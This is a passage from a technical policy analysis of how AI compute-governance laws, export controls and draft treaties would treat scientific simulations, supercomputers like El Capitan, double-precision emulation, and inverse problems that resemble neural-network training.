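Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 federal bill that took the approach in the middle column. The bill would have covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the model was general-purpose. It would therefore have covered a very large weather model but not a simulation. A law of this type depends much more on the meaning of "training", since nothing else in the definition would exempt a calculation like the FeMoco project.

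A generality requirement can miss dangerous narrow models. A model that designs proteins, for example, might help someone make a toxin while being useless for anything else. Executive Order 14110 addressed this by setting a lower threshold for models trained on the kind of data that concerned its drafters. That seems better than dropping the generality requirement, which would also bring in weather models, chess programs and many other harmless systems.

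Model-based laws also avoid a problem with exclusion clauses. If a law exempted "scientific simulation", a company could label a training run as simulation and argue that it was exempt. Under SB 53 the label has no legal effect, so a company that trained a general model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be a frontier developer even if it had reserved the supercomputer for climate research.

But a regulator still has to find out that the model exists. Developers who sell their models announce them, so a regulator has a product to examine and can ask how it was made. If a developer trains in secret and releases nothing, the regulator has no product to examine, and an inspector at the computing centre might see only a large job on many chips. This weakness is modest in a reporting law aimed at companies with public products, but serious in a cap, which is meant to stop the training before there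 is a model.

### The federal proposals

Three proposals for federal regulation were before Congress in early December 2026. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows the state laws closely. It defines a foundation model by the same features of broad data, generality and adaptability, but also requires that the model be made available or used "in interstate or foreign commerce". It sets the frontier threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It does not define "training", and its definitions do not mention scientific computing.

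One provision of the July text would help science indirectly. It would let a new Commerce Department official raise the operation threshold but not lower it. The official would have to aim for a level that covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes others. Because the threshold could not be lowered, it could not fall towards the totals of ordinary simulations, as it might if regulators tried to keep pace with better training methods. But the official also could not lower it if dangerous models needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is a realistic worry given Anthropic's recent training figures.

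Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised version with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Government evaluators would test the models under the SAFE AI Act, and independent organisations would do so under the other two. The article mentions no definition of training or exemption for science in any of the three. This is weak evidence that the proposals lack them, because a short news article could easily leave out such details.

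The details in the article suggest that all three still regulate models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Scientists also publish their simulation results, and OpenCosmo gives the public access to those from Frontier-E, but releasing a data set is different from releasing a model.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a compute cap. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to keep within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one such input, so CAISI could presumably limit training compute. The limit would not cover a cosmology simulation, because it contributes nothing to a frontier model. It might cover a company's simulation of robots or chemical reactions if the company used the results as training data, even though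 the simulation itself trains nothing. This wording is broader than SB 53's list, which covers only the training run and later changes to the model.

### Whether "model" and "generality" are too vague

Critics can fairly object that these laws replace a precise number with imprecise words. The state laws do not specify how broad a data set must be or how many tasks make a wide range. The word "model" is also hard to define. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that developers merge models, compress them and use one to train another, which makes it difficult to say where one model ends and the next begins. It therefore reads the word broadly, treating everything a developer does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

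The Commission argues that nobody could write a complete list of the abilities that make a model general-purpose, because models and their uses vary too much. It therefore offers its criterion as a quick test with exceptions. A large model does not count as general-purpose if it can do only a few things, and a smaller one does count if its abilities are unusually broad. The Commission writes that "a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary". The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

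This is a reasonable answer for the duties that the EU imposes. A developer who passes 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk. The developer must support that argument with evidence, such as test results, the model's design and the kinds of output it can produce. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must let the developer respond to a draft decision. The obligations continue in the meantime, but the developer doesn't have to stop training, so a slow or mistaken decision means more paperwork and perhaps some expense.

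A ban would be harder to run if it depended on how many tasks the finished model could do. A research group may wait months for time on a large machine and needs to know before it starts whether its calculation is legal. Under such a ban, the group might not know until the work was over. The ban would probably need advance rulings, or a list of approved kinds of model like the Commission's examples.

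The vagueness matters much more for scientific models with broad uses than for simulations. Suppose a laboratory trained one network on data about weather, combustion and the hot gas inside fusion reactors, and other scientists then adapted it to dozens of problems. The laboratory might advertise it as a foundation model for physics. That description could count against the laboratory under the state laws, since it would be claiming a broad data set and a wide range of tasks. The EU's guidance is less likely to cover the network, because it would not generate language and the Commission's example treats modelling "weather patterns or physical systems" as a narrow set of tasks.

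Few such cases arise under the state laws at present, because only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm cites forecasts of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If legislators lowered the threshold to 10²⁴, many more scientific models could exceed it, and whether the law covered each one would depend on the meaning of "generality".

California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The operation count meets the first two criteria well, because a developer can plan it in advance and express it as one number. Generality meets them less well. Outsiders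 can test a released model for generality more easily than they can check how many operations went into it, but they can do neither while the model is still being trained on someone else's machine.

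## Rules that attach to the machine, and what hardware can show

A regulator who wants to find a training run before it produces a model can start with the machines. Large clusters are hard to hide, and anyone who knows the number and type of chips in one can calculate its capacity. A rule based on capacity applies to a machine because of what it could do, so it covers even a supercomputer that has only ever run climate simulations. The model-based laws would not cover that machine.

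Four texts define machines by their capacity: a clause of Executive Order 14110, the US export-control definition of a supercomputer, MIRI's draft treaty, and a US rule of November 2026 on renting chips remotely. They measure capacity differently, so the same machine can be far above one threshold and below another.

### El Capitan under Executive Order 14110

Besides its thresholds for models, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large computing clusters. The clause covered machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI". That phrase more naturally describes the machines' capacity than their owner's purpose. On that reading, officials would have measured each machine's speed at the kind of arithmetic training uses, though the order did not name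 a number format. If the phrase referred to purpose instead, a machine used only for simulation would have been exempt.

El Capitan shows how much that omission matters. It has 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, and AMD's data sheet lists the chip's peak speed in each format. Some of these speeds assume sparsity, meaning that two of every four stored numbers are zero and the chip skips them. AMD counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, which doubles the listed speed.

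| Format | One MI300A (10¹² operations/s) | El Capitan (operations/s) | Share of 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary units | 61.3 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |
| FP64, matrix units | 122.6 | 5.5 × 10¹⁸ | 5% |
| FP16 | 980.6 | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 44% |
| FP16 with sparsity | 1,961.2 | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ | 87% |
| FP8 | 1,961.2 | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ | 87% |
| FP8 with sparsity | 3,922.3 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 175% |

Only the FP8 figure with sparsity is above the threshold. Developers rarely train with this kind of sparsity, so that figure is the least realistic measure of training speed. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, proposed detailed reporting rules that excluded sparsity from the calculation. Under those rules, El Capitan would have stayed below the threshold, though a machine with about 51,000 of the same chips would have exceeded it. BIS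 never completed the rules, and President Trump revoked the order a few months later.

Companies advertise speeds in whichever number format suits them. Oracle announced a cluster of 800,000 Nvidia chips with a speed of 16 × 10²¹ operations per second. According to heise's *Zettascale10*, that figure is the sum of the chips' speeds in a 4-bit format. Their combined double-precision peak would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ if they were all Nvidia's B200 model, and about 10¹⁸, roughly the Linpack speed of Aurora, if they were all the later B300.

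### The export-control definition

American export officials have used double-precision speed since 2006 to identify the computers that matter most to national security. They had considered counting processors or adding the speed of memory and network connections to the formula. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), these alternatives were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. Officials concluded that double-precision speed was the most meaningful measure of high-performance computing.

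The current definition of a supercomputer, which the Bureau of Industry and Security applies to certain exports, still reflects that choice. A system qualifies if it has a theoretical peak of at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 2 × 10¹⁷ in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, which is equivalent to 400 racks and the floor space between them. An explanatory note lists scientific and engineering work as a typical use, so the definition covers scientific machines by design. About 4 per cent of El Capitan would be enough to meet the performance threshold.

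Clusters built for AI can meet it too. TOP500 lists *Njoerd*, a machine of Nvidia H100 chips owned by the cloud company Northern Data Group, with a double-precision peak of 1.06 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The listed core count implies 244 servers with eight chips each, which would almost certainly fit in the permitted volume. Njoerd's FP8 speed is only about 4 per cent of the executive order's threshold.

The 32-bit alternative has become important because Nvidia has heavily cut double-precision performance. A cluster would need about 80,000 B300 chips to reach 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in double precision, but fewer than 2,700 to reach the 32-bit figure. Without the alternative, some of the world's largest AI clusters would not count as supercomputers.

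### The draft treaty's covered chip cluster

MIRI's draft treaty uses a much lower threshold. In the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, a "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if they work on a job together, or if the links between their host computers have a combined bandwidth of more than 25 gigabits per second. The draft's examples include three eight-chip servers in one building and "every supercomputer".

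The treaty measures capacity in total processing performance (TPP), a unit borrowed from export control. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second and excluding sparsity, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. For the H100, this is 990 × 16, or 15,840. The number format usually makes little difference, because a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP. The MI300A, for example, scores about 15,690 in both FP16 and FP8. By this measure, El Capitan is equivalent to about 44,100 H100s, or about 2,760 times the treaty's threshold. Five of its 11,136 nodes would be enough to exceed the threshold.

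The definition of an AI chip includes hardware that was "not originally designed for AI uses but can be effectively repurposed". That probably covers LineShine, the Chinese machine without graphics processors. According to Dongarra (2026), its LX2 processor reaches 60.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s in FP64 and 241.2 × 10¹² in FP16. That works out to about 3,860 TPP in either format, a quarter of an H100's score. To achieve its Linpack speed, LineShine must contain at least 36,000 of these processors, which equal nearly 9,000 H100s in TPP.

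In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit to the definition, so a cluster now also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's researchers had worried that somebody could train a large model on thousands of small groups of chips connected over the internet, each too small to count under the old definition. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports the results of a simulator built to study such networks. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secret training and forces an evader to use five times as many sites.

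The change also lowers the threshold for scientific machines. An MI300A has 128 gigabytes of memory, so three of El Capitan's four-chip nodes would be enough to pass the limit, down from five. For LineShine, the number depends on what counts as "accelerator memory". Each processor has 32 gigabytes of very fast memory and 256 gigabytes of slower memory. It would take 41 processors to pass the limit if only the fast memory counts, or five if both kinds do.

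The treaty allows anyone to own a covered cluster, but the owner must register it and inspectors would monitor what it does. El Capitan would be easy to register, since its location is public, but much harder to monitor, because its main job is to run classified simulations of nuclear weapons. Although a university department with three H100 servers has no such secrets, it would have to deal with an international inspectorate to keep simulating proteins. The low threshold makes sense if the aim is to stop evaders from combining small clusters. However, it would put a great many ordinary research groups under supervision, and inspectors would still need a way to tell simulation from training.

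### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until last month, the US controlled the sale of advanced chips to China but mostly let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A new rule that took effect on November 19 narrows that exception.

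The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that the supplier knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the total includes linked data centres that share work as one system. Twelve million TPP is roughly the capacity of 750 H100s, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*, and El Capitan has 58 times as much.

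The stated aim is to stop the customers from training or running advanced AI models, but the threshold depends on the capacity provided and the customer's nationality, regardless of how the customer uses the chips. If a Chinese engineering firm rented 800 H100s in Malaysia to simulate airflow over a wing, the chips' supplier would need a licence just as if the firm were training a chatbot.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a website displays, because they do not pose the same threat. TechPowerUp reports that this is the only exemption and that it does not cover anything that generates text, images, video or code. Since the bureau was willing to exempt recommender systems, which are themselves trained models, it could presumably have written a similar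 exemption for simulation. A supplier would then have had to check whether a customer's jobs really were simulations, much as it must now check claims about recommender systems.

| Text | Threshold | El Capitan's capacity, as a multiple of the threshold | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations/s "for training AI" | 0.03 to 1.7, depending on format | Report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
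| Export definition of a supercomputer | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in FP64, or 2 × 10¹⁷ in FP32, within a set volume | About 27 (FP64) | Limits on supplying such machines to some countries | In force |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 GB of memory | About 2,760 by speed | Registration and monitoring | Proposed |
| US remote-access rule | 12 million TPP provided to certain foreign companies | 58 | Licence for supplying the chips | In force since November 2026 |

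### Whether the chips reveal the workload

These texts need to cover so many scientific machines because the hardware alone does not show what kind of work a machine is for. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists two parts of this problem as unsolved: specifying which chips and clusters are suited to training, and classifying the work they do.

One obvious test is to compare a chip's speed in double precision with its speed in short formats. Simulations have traditionally needed double precision, while training relies on matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of short numbers very quickly. The table gives peak speeds without sparsity, using Dongarra's figures for the LX2 and the manufacturers' for the other chips.

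| Chip | FP64 (10¹² FLOP/s) | FP16 (10¹² FLOP/s) | FP16 speed ÷ FP64 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LX2 (in LineShine) | 60.3 | 241.2 | 4 |
| AMD MI300A (in El Capitan) | 122.6 | 980.6 | 8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 990 | 15 |
| Nvidia B200 | 37 | 2,250 | 61 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.25 | 2,250 | 1,800 |

The ratio is informative about the B300 because nobody would buy thousands of them to run conventional double-precision simulations, so a large B300 cluster is probably for AI. It is much less informative about the MI300A, which does double-precision arithmetic nearly twice as fast as an H100 and matches it in FP16. An inspector who found El Capitan in an unmarked building could tell that its owner cared about science, but could not rule out that it was also being used to train language models.

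Even the inference about the B300 is weakening, because programmers have found ways to get double-precision answers from chips with hardly any double-precision circuits.

### Double precision from short numbers

The usual method is the Ozaki scheme, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and other Japanese researchers developed. It works like long multiplication. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers, and someone wants to multiply 1,234 by 5,678. They can split each number into two slices, 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, and multiply every pair:

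- 12 × 56 = 672, which stands for 6,720,000
- 12 × 78 = 936, which stands for 93,600
- 34 × 56 = 1,904, which stands for 190,400
- 34 × 78 = 2,652

The sum is 7,006,652, which is the exact answer. This takes four short multiplications instead of one long one. Leaving out the last product changes the answer by only 0.04 per cent, so three would be enough if less accuracy were needed.

A chip applies the same idea to whole matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers:

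1. The program scales each row of the first matrix, and each column of the second, so that the numbers in it share one exponent.
2. It cuts every number into slices short enough for the chip's 8-bit matrix units. A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits, and a slice holds about seven, so it needs eight slices.
3. The matrix units multiply the slices of one matrix by those of the other. They add up the products in 32-bit integers, which are long enough to avoid rounding errors.
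4. The program shifts each result to its proper place and adds them all together in higher precision.

Eight slices on each side make 64 pairs. The pairs of least significant slices hardly affect the answer, and dropping them leaves 36. The chip therefore does 36 short matrix multiplications in place of one long one. This is worthwhile if its short arithmetic is more than 36 times as fast as its double precision, with some allowance for the time spent splitting and adding.

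A newer version needs fewer multiplications. It turns the entries into whole numbers and replaces each with its remainders after division by several small numbers. To multiply 23 by 31, for example, one can multiply their remainders after division by 9, 10 and 11. This gives 2, 3 and 9 as the remainders of the product, which is 713, the only whole number below 990 with all three. For double precision, the method needs about 15 divisors and one short matrix multiplication for each. Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura (2025), in *Ozaki Scheme II*, measured 56.6 to 80.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s on Nvidia's GH200, whose H100-type processor has a native double-precision peak of 67 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

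The advantage is greater on newer chips, which have less native double precision. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Anders and colleagues, 2025) reports that emulation multiplied matrices up to 2.3 times as fast as native arithmetic on Nvidia's GB200, and up to 13.2 times as fast on a workstation chip with very little double precision. When the numbers in one row differ enormously in size, sharing an exponent makes the small ones lose digits. The paper's program checks for this beforehand and, where necessary, uses more slices or switches to native arithmetic. The check added less than 10 per cent to the running time.

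Chip makers have a commercial reason to rely on emulation, because double-precision circuits take up space that AI customers would rather see filled with matrix units. Nvidia advertises 33 × 10¹² FLOP/s of native double precision for Rubin, the generation it presented in January 2026, and 200 × 10¹² with emulation. AMD is keeping fast native double precision in its MI430X, a chip aimed at science. Nicholas Malaya of AMD told the technology site The Register that emulation does well on benchmarks but is not obviously good for real physical simulations. His objection has some force, because emulation speeds up only the multiplication of large matrices, which dominates some chemistry calculations and the Linpack test. It would not speed up the heat simulation described earlier, which has no such matrices.

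### What emulation does to an operation count

Emulation greatly increases the number of operations counted for the same scientific result. The table shows two counts for a calculation with 10²³ double-precision operations, all in matrix multiplication: the number of operations the chip performs, and the number under the draft treaty's rule, which counts a 64-bit operation as four 16-bit ones.

| Method | Plain count | Draft treaty's count |
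|---|---|---|
| Native double precision | 10²³ | 4 × 10²³ |
| Emulation with 36 products | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Emulation with 15 remainders | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

The native calculation stays below 10²⁴ operations on both counts, and both emulated versions exceed it. The wording of a law can also change the result. California counts "integer or floating-point operations", so it would count 8-bit integer products in full. The EU's threshold mentions only floating-point operations, so on a literal reading it would exclude them. The EU would count them if the program used FP8 instead, as Mukunoki (2025) does in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*. Programmers may well have to use FP8 on the B300, because Nvidia cut its 8-bit integer speed too.

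A regulator could avoid the inflation by counting the operations the programmer requested rather than those the chip performed. Linpack already does this, since its score comes from a formula based on problem size. But an AI developer could then describe ordinary 8-bit training as emulated double precision and divide the total by 36. To prevent this, an inspector would need to check that the program combined its low-precision products into double-precision results.

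The export definition also does not specify whether emulated speed counts as double-precision capacity. About 3,000 Rubin chips would reach 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with native arithmetic, but 500 would be enough with emulation.

Emulation also removes a potentially useful clue. Heavy use of 8-bit matrix units was once a fairly clear sign of AI, but a chemist running an emulated calculation on AI chips now uses the same units heavily.

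### Memory and networks

Memory capacity does not separate the two kinds of work either. Training typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the parameter, its gradient and some running averages. A model with 405 billion parameters therefore needs about 6.5 terabytes, plus room for intermediate results. Frontier-E tracked four trillion particles, and their positions and velocities alone take about 96 terabytes as 32-bit numbers. A memory limit tight enough to obstruct training would have made this simulation impossible.

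Memory speed is a poor test for a different reason. Slow memory would hold back most simulations more than training, because training does more arithmetic on each number it fetches. Regulators do use memory speed, mainly because running a finished language model depends on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the treatment of some chip sales to China. The chip in El Capitan is below both limits that the law firm Pillsbury gives for this treatment, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

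The network is slightly better evidence. According to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, designers of AI machines favour networks with several parallel layers of switches, because training constantly combines results from all the chips. They also put a lot of fast storage inside each node, since training reads relatively little data for the amount of computing it does. Traditional scientific machines usually have a large shared file system instead, and a network that also handles quick messages between individual nodes.

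These differences reflect what works best for each use. Training can still run on a scientific machine, perhaps less efficiently, and an owner who wanted to disguise an AI cluster could buy a shared file system. The software that assigns jobs to nodes doesn't reliably distinguish the two either, since Slurm, the usual choice at scientific centres, also runs Meta's large training clusters, according to Lockwood.

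### Chips designed to limit training

If existing hardware cannot separate the workloads, manufacturers might build chips that run simulations well and train models badly. They could, for example, keep the double-precision units and leave out the low-precision matrix units. At 40 per cent of its FP16 peak, El Capitan would do 10²⁴ training operations in about 16 hours. If its chips could do only ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, the same work would take eleven days, and training a model like Llama 3.1 405B would take about 13 months instead of 25 days.

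A sixteenfold slowdown would matter a great deal to a company racing its competitors, but it would not enforce the draft treaty's ban, since a determined owner could still pass 10²⁴ operations in under two weeks. LineShine has the most science-friendly ratio in the table of chips, yet it is large enough that, at 40 per cent of its FP16 peak, it could train a model like Llama 3.1 405B in about four months.

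The change would also slow scientific programs, some more than others. Frontier-E would probably have lost little speed, because it did almost all its arithmetic in 32 bits. The FeMoco calculation ran 3.9 times as fast in mixed precision as in double precision, so it would have taken nearly four times as long on a machine without short formats. Such a machine would also be slow at emulation and at training the scientific models that more and more laboratories combine with their simulations.

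Another proposal, the "fixed set" design described in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), would let chips exchange data quickly within a small group but prevent them from joining a larger cluster. This would obstruct the usual way of training large models, but simulations need fast links too. Suppose each MI300A held a block of the heat simulation measuring 1,000 cells on each side. Updating the block would take about 3 milliseconds if memory speed were the only limit. Sending its six faces to the neighbouring blocks over a link of 25 gigabits per second would take 15 milliseconds, so the chip would spend most of its time waiting. Production codes do more work per cell, so they would be slowed less.

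Training can adapt to slow links more easily than simulation can. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results, and in one experiment they communicated 500 times less often without making the model worse. A simulation cannot skip exchanges like this, because each cell needs its neighbours' current values at every step. A network restriction could therefore harm science more than the training it was meant to prevent.

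A manufacturer could also leave the hardware at full strength but have the chip slow itself down when it detects a forbidden task. In 2021 Nvidia sold a graphics card that halved its speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and in 2022 the mining company NiceHash published software that restored full speed. Ethereum mining should have been much easier to detect than AI training because it used a single fixed algorithm, while developers can rearrange training calculations in many ways.

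## Draft treaty wording and the scientific calculations that resemble training

Unlike current laws, MIRI's draft treaty defines a training run in its Article II. The definition is the same in the version that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in the longer version by Scher and colleagues.

A training run is any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Parameters are "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network". The definition's examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over training settings.

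Much of this wording excludes very little. Every program is a computational process, and "other search/learning methods" could cover almost any way of improving a set of numbers. Which calculations count therefore depends on "an AI's" and the parenthesis about neural networks. Unlike EU rules, the definition has no test of generality, so a network that only predicts rain counts as much as a chatbot does.

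If a laboratory's work counted as training and used more than 10²² operations, it would have to give officials access to all its training code and data. Scher and colleagues' version also requires American and Chinese inspectors to be on site and to approve the run in writing before it starts, and it allows the code to use only techniques on an approved list. A weather service that needs a new forecast every twelve hours could hardly meet these requirements. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions, as it might for self-driving vehicles or medical technology, but the United States or China could veto them.

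### An earlier and broader draft

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote an earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) dates it to 2023. The draft does not define a training run. Its thresholds apply to the compute "required to develop" AI systems, so its scope depends on what counts as AI.

The draft treaty gives six descriptions of AI, and a system that meets any one of them counts as AI. One covers a machine-based system that takes in data, turns it into a model automatically or by hand, and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. A conventional weather forecasting system fits this description closely. Satellites and buoys supply the data, a program uses the data to work out the state of the atmosphere, and the output is a prediction.

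The treaty's thresholds are also low. It would require systems above 10²¹ operations to meet safety rules and would prohibit those above 10²⁴. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review have starting thresholds between 10²³ and 10²⁵. El Capitan would pass 10²¹ operations in about nine minutes at its Linpack speed.

Miotti and Wasil probably had learned systems in mind, and a hand-coded weather model takes little compute to develop. But their draft defines compute to include the power used to run a system as well as to train it, so whether it covers such a model is debatable. MIRI's wording is much clearer because it specifies a process and the numbers it changes.

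### How scientists work backwards from measurements

A treaty that defined training as gradient-based optimisation of parameters, without mentioning neural networks, would cover both language model training and a large family of scientific calculations called inverse problems.

An ordinary simulation starts from known inputs and calculates what happens. In an inverse problem, scientists have measurements of what happened and look for the inputs that best explain them. Let θ stand for the unknown inputs and u for everything the simulation calculates. The physical equations are F(u, θ) = 0, and J(u, θ) is a single number for the mismatch between the simulation and the measurements. The problem is then:

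minimise J(u, θ) subject to F(u, θ) = 0

In the heat simulation described earlier, θ could be the starting temperature of every cell, u all the later temperatures, and J the squared differences from a few thermometer readings.

To improve θ, the program needs the gradient of J. The adjoint method obtains the whole gradient with roughly as much computation as one more simulation. Changing one unknown at a time and rerunning the simulation would take a billion simulations for a billion unknowns.

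A small change dθ in the inputs causes a change du in the state. The physical equations must still hold, so:

(∂F/∂u) du + (∂F/∂θ) dθ = 0

The mismatch changes by:

dJ = (∂J/∂u) du + (∂J/∂θ) dθ

The expensive part is du, since finding it takes a separate simulation for each unknown. To eliminate it, choose a row of numbers λ, one for each equation in F, so that:

λ (∂F/∂u) = ∂J/∂u

Then (∂J/∂u) du equals λ (∂F/∂u) du, which by the first equation equals −λ (∂F/∂θ) dθ. Substituting this gives:

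dJ = [∂J/∂θ − λ (∂F/∂θ)] dθ

The expression in square brackets is the gradient. It does not contain du, and the same λ is used for every unknown. Bannister shows in *Variational data assimilation I* that a forecaster can either substitute the model into the mismatch or treat the model as a constraint, and that both approaches lead to the adjoint method.

### The same calculation in a neural network

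Now let the simulation advance in steps, with each state calculated from the one before:

uₖ₊₁ = fₖ(uₖ, θₖ)

The equation for λ becomes a rule that starts at the last step and works backwards:

λₖ = λₖ₊₁ (∂fₖ/∂uₖ) + ∂J/∂uₖ

The gradient for the inputs at step k is λₖ₊₁ (∂fₖ/∂θₖ), plus ∂J/∂θₖ if the mismatch depends on those inputs directly.

The steps in these formulas can be layers of a neural network instead of moments in time. If fₖ is a layer, θₖ its weights, uₖ its input and J the loss, the formulas describe backpropagation, the standard method for computing the gradient in the backward pass of training.

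A small example shows both uses. A quantity starts at 8 and halves twice, giving 4 and then 2, but an instrument measures the final value as 3. J is half the squared error. The backward rule starts with λ = 2 − 3 = −1 and halves it at each step, giving −0.5 and then −0.25. Raising the starting value slightly therefore reduces J by a quarter of the amount added. A forecaster would leave the halving unchanged, because it represents the physics, and raise the starting value to 12. A developer training a two-layer network would keep the input at 8 and adjust the two multipliers. The same backward pass gives the gradient for the second multiplier, −1 × 4 = −4.

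Researchers have recognised this equivalence for years. *Learning 4DVAR inversion directly from observations* (2022) notes it for weather forecasting. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, 2015) describes backpropagation as a special case of a broader family of techniques for differentiating computer programs. Machine learning researchers and specialists in those techniques sometimes discovered the same results independently.

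The two fields can also share software. *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation* (2024) describes a forecasting method built with JAX, a library many AI developers use. JAX calculated the gradients, so the researchers did not have to write an adjoint program by hand. An inspector who found JAX and a backward pass in a customer's code would still not know whether the customer was training a model.

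### Weather forecasts and earthquakes

The most routine example is four-dimensional variational data assimilation (4D-Var), which weather services use to estimate the current state of the atmosphere before forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used it since 1997. The program searches for a starting state that is close to the previous forecast and that, when simulated forward, also matches the observations from a twelve-hour window. A function, J, adds up the mismatch with the forecast and the mismatch with the observations.

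According to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the current system makes four rounds of corrections, each at a finer resolution than the last. Within each round, an iterative method uses the gradient of J to find the best correction. The finest round has 512² = 262,144 coefficients for each variable at each vertical level. ECMWF's forecast model has 137 levels, so five variables would give about 180 million unknowns.

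This is gradient-based optimisation, and forecasters may call the unknowns "parameters". Bannister (2001), in *DARC Technical Report No. 2*, uses the word for a model's initial conditions as well as its adjustable settings. A law without the neural-network parenthesis could therefore treat every ECMWF analysis as a training run. A single analysis would fall below a threshold of 10²² operations, since even a program sustaining 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would need eleven days to reach it. But the definition of training should exclude something so plainly different without relying on a threshold.

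Seismic imaging has the same structure. Here θ is the speed of sound or shear waves at each point underground, F is the wave equation, and J measures the mismatch between simulated shaking and seismometer records. The adjoint calculation sends that mismatch back through the simulated rock. A survey that solved for one wave speed per cell in a block of crust 1,000 cells on each side would have a billion unknowns.

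Henneking, Camier and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale*, solved an inverse problem of that size for tsunami warnings. They wanted to use pressure sensors on the seabed to infer how the seafloor moves during an earthquake off the Pacific coast of North America. The unknowns were the seafloor's vertical speed at 2,416,530 points in each of 420 seconds, or 1.015 billion numbers. The language model behind the EU's figure of 10²³ operations has about as many parameters.

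The team tested the method on a simulated earthquake of magnitude 8.7 with 600 hypothetical sensors. They ran the inversion on Perlmutter and used El Capitan for a separate test of how well their wave simulation scaled. The 55.5 trillion unknowns in that test made up the simulated state, u, and the program did not fit them to measurements.

### When a faster method changes the legal answer

The usual method for solving the tsunami problem, conjugate gradients, requires a forward and an adjoint simulation at every iteration. Henneking and colleagues estimate that it would take about 250,000 iterations and 50 years on 512 Nvidia A100 chips.

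They avoided this by using a property of the equations. If the seafloor moves one second later, the sensors receive the same signal one second later, so a single adjoint simulation per sensor gives the response for every moment. The team ran 621 simulations, one for each of the 600 sensors and 21 forecast locations, in 538 hours on the 512 chips. With those results stored, the program can infer the seafloor's motion from new readings in under 0.2 seconds by solving the equations directly instead of searching for the answer.

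The team's best code reached 6.5 per cent of peak speed on El Capitan's chips. At the same efficiency, the A100s would perform about 6 × 10²⁰ operations in the 538 hours and about 5 × 10²³ in the 50 years. Counting each 64-bit operation as four 16-bit ones, as the draft treaty probably would, raises these totals to 2.5 × 10²¹ and 2 × 10²⁴.

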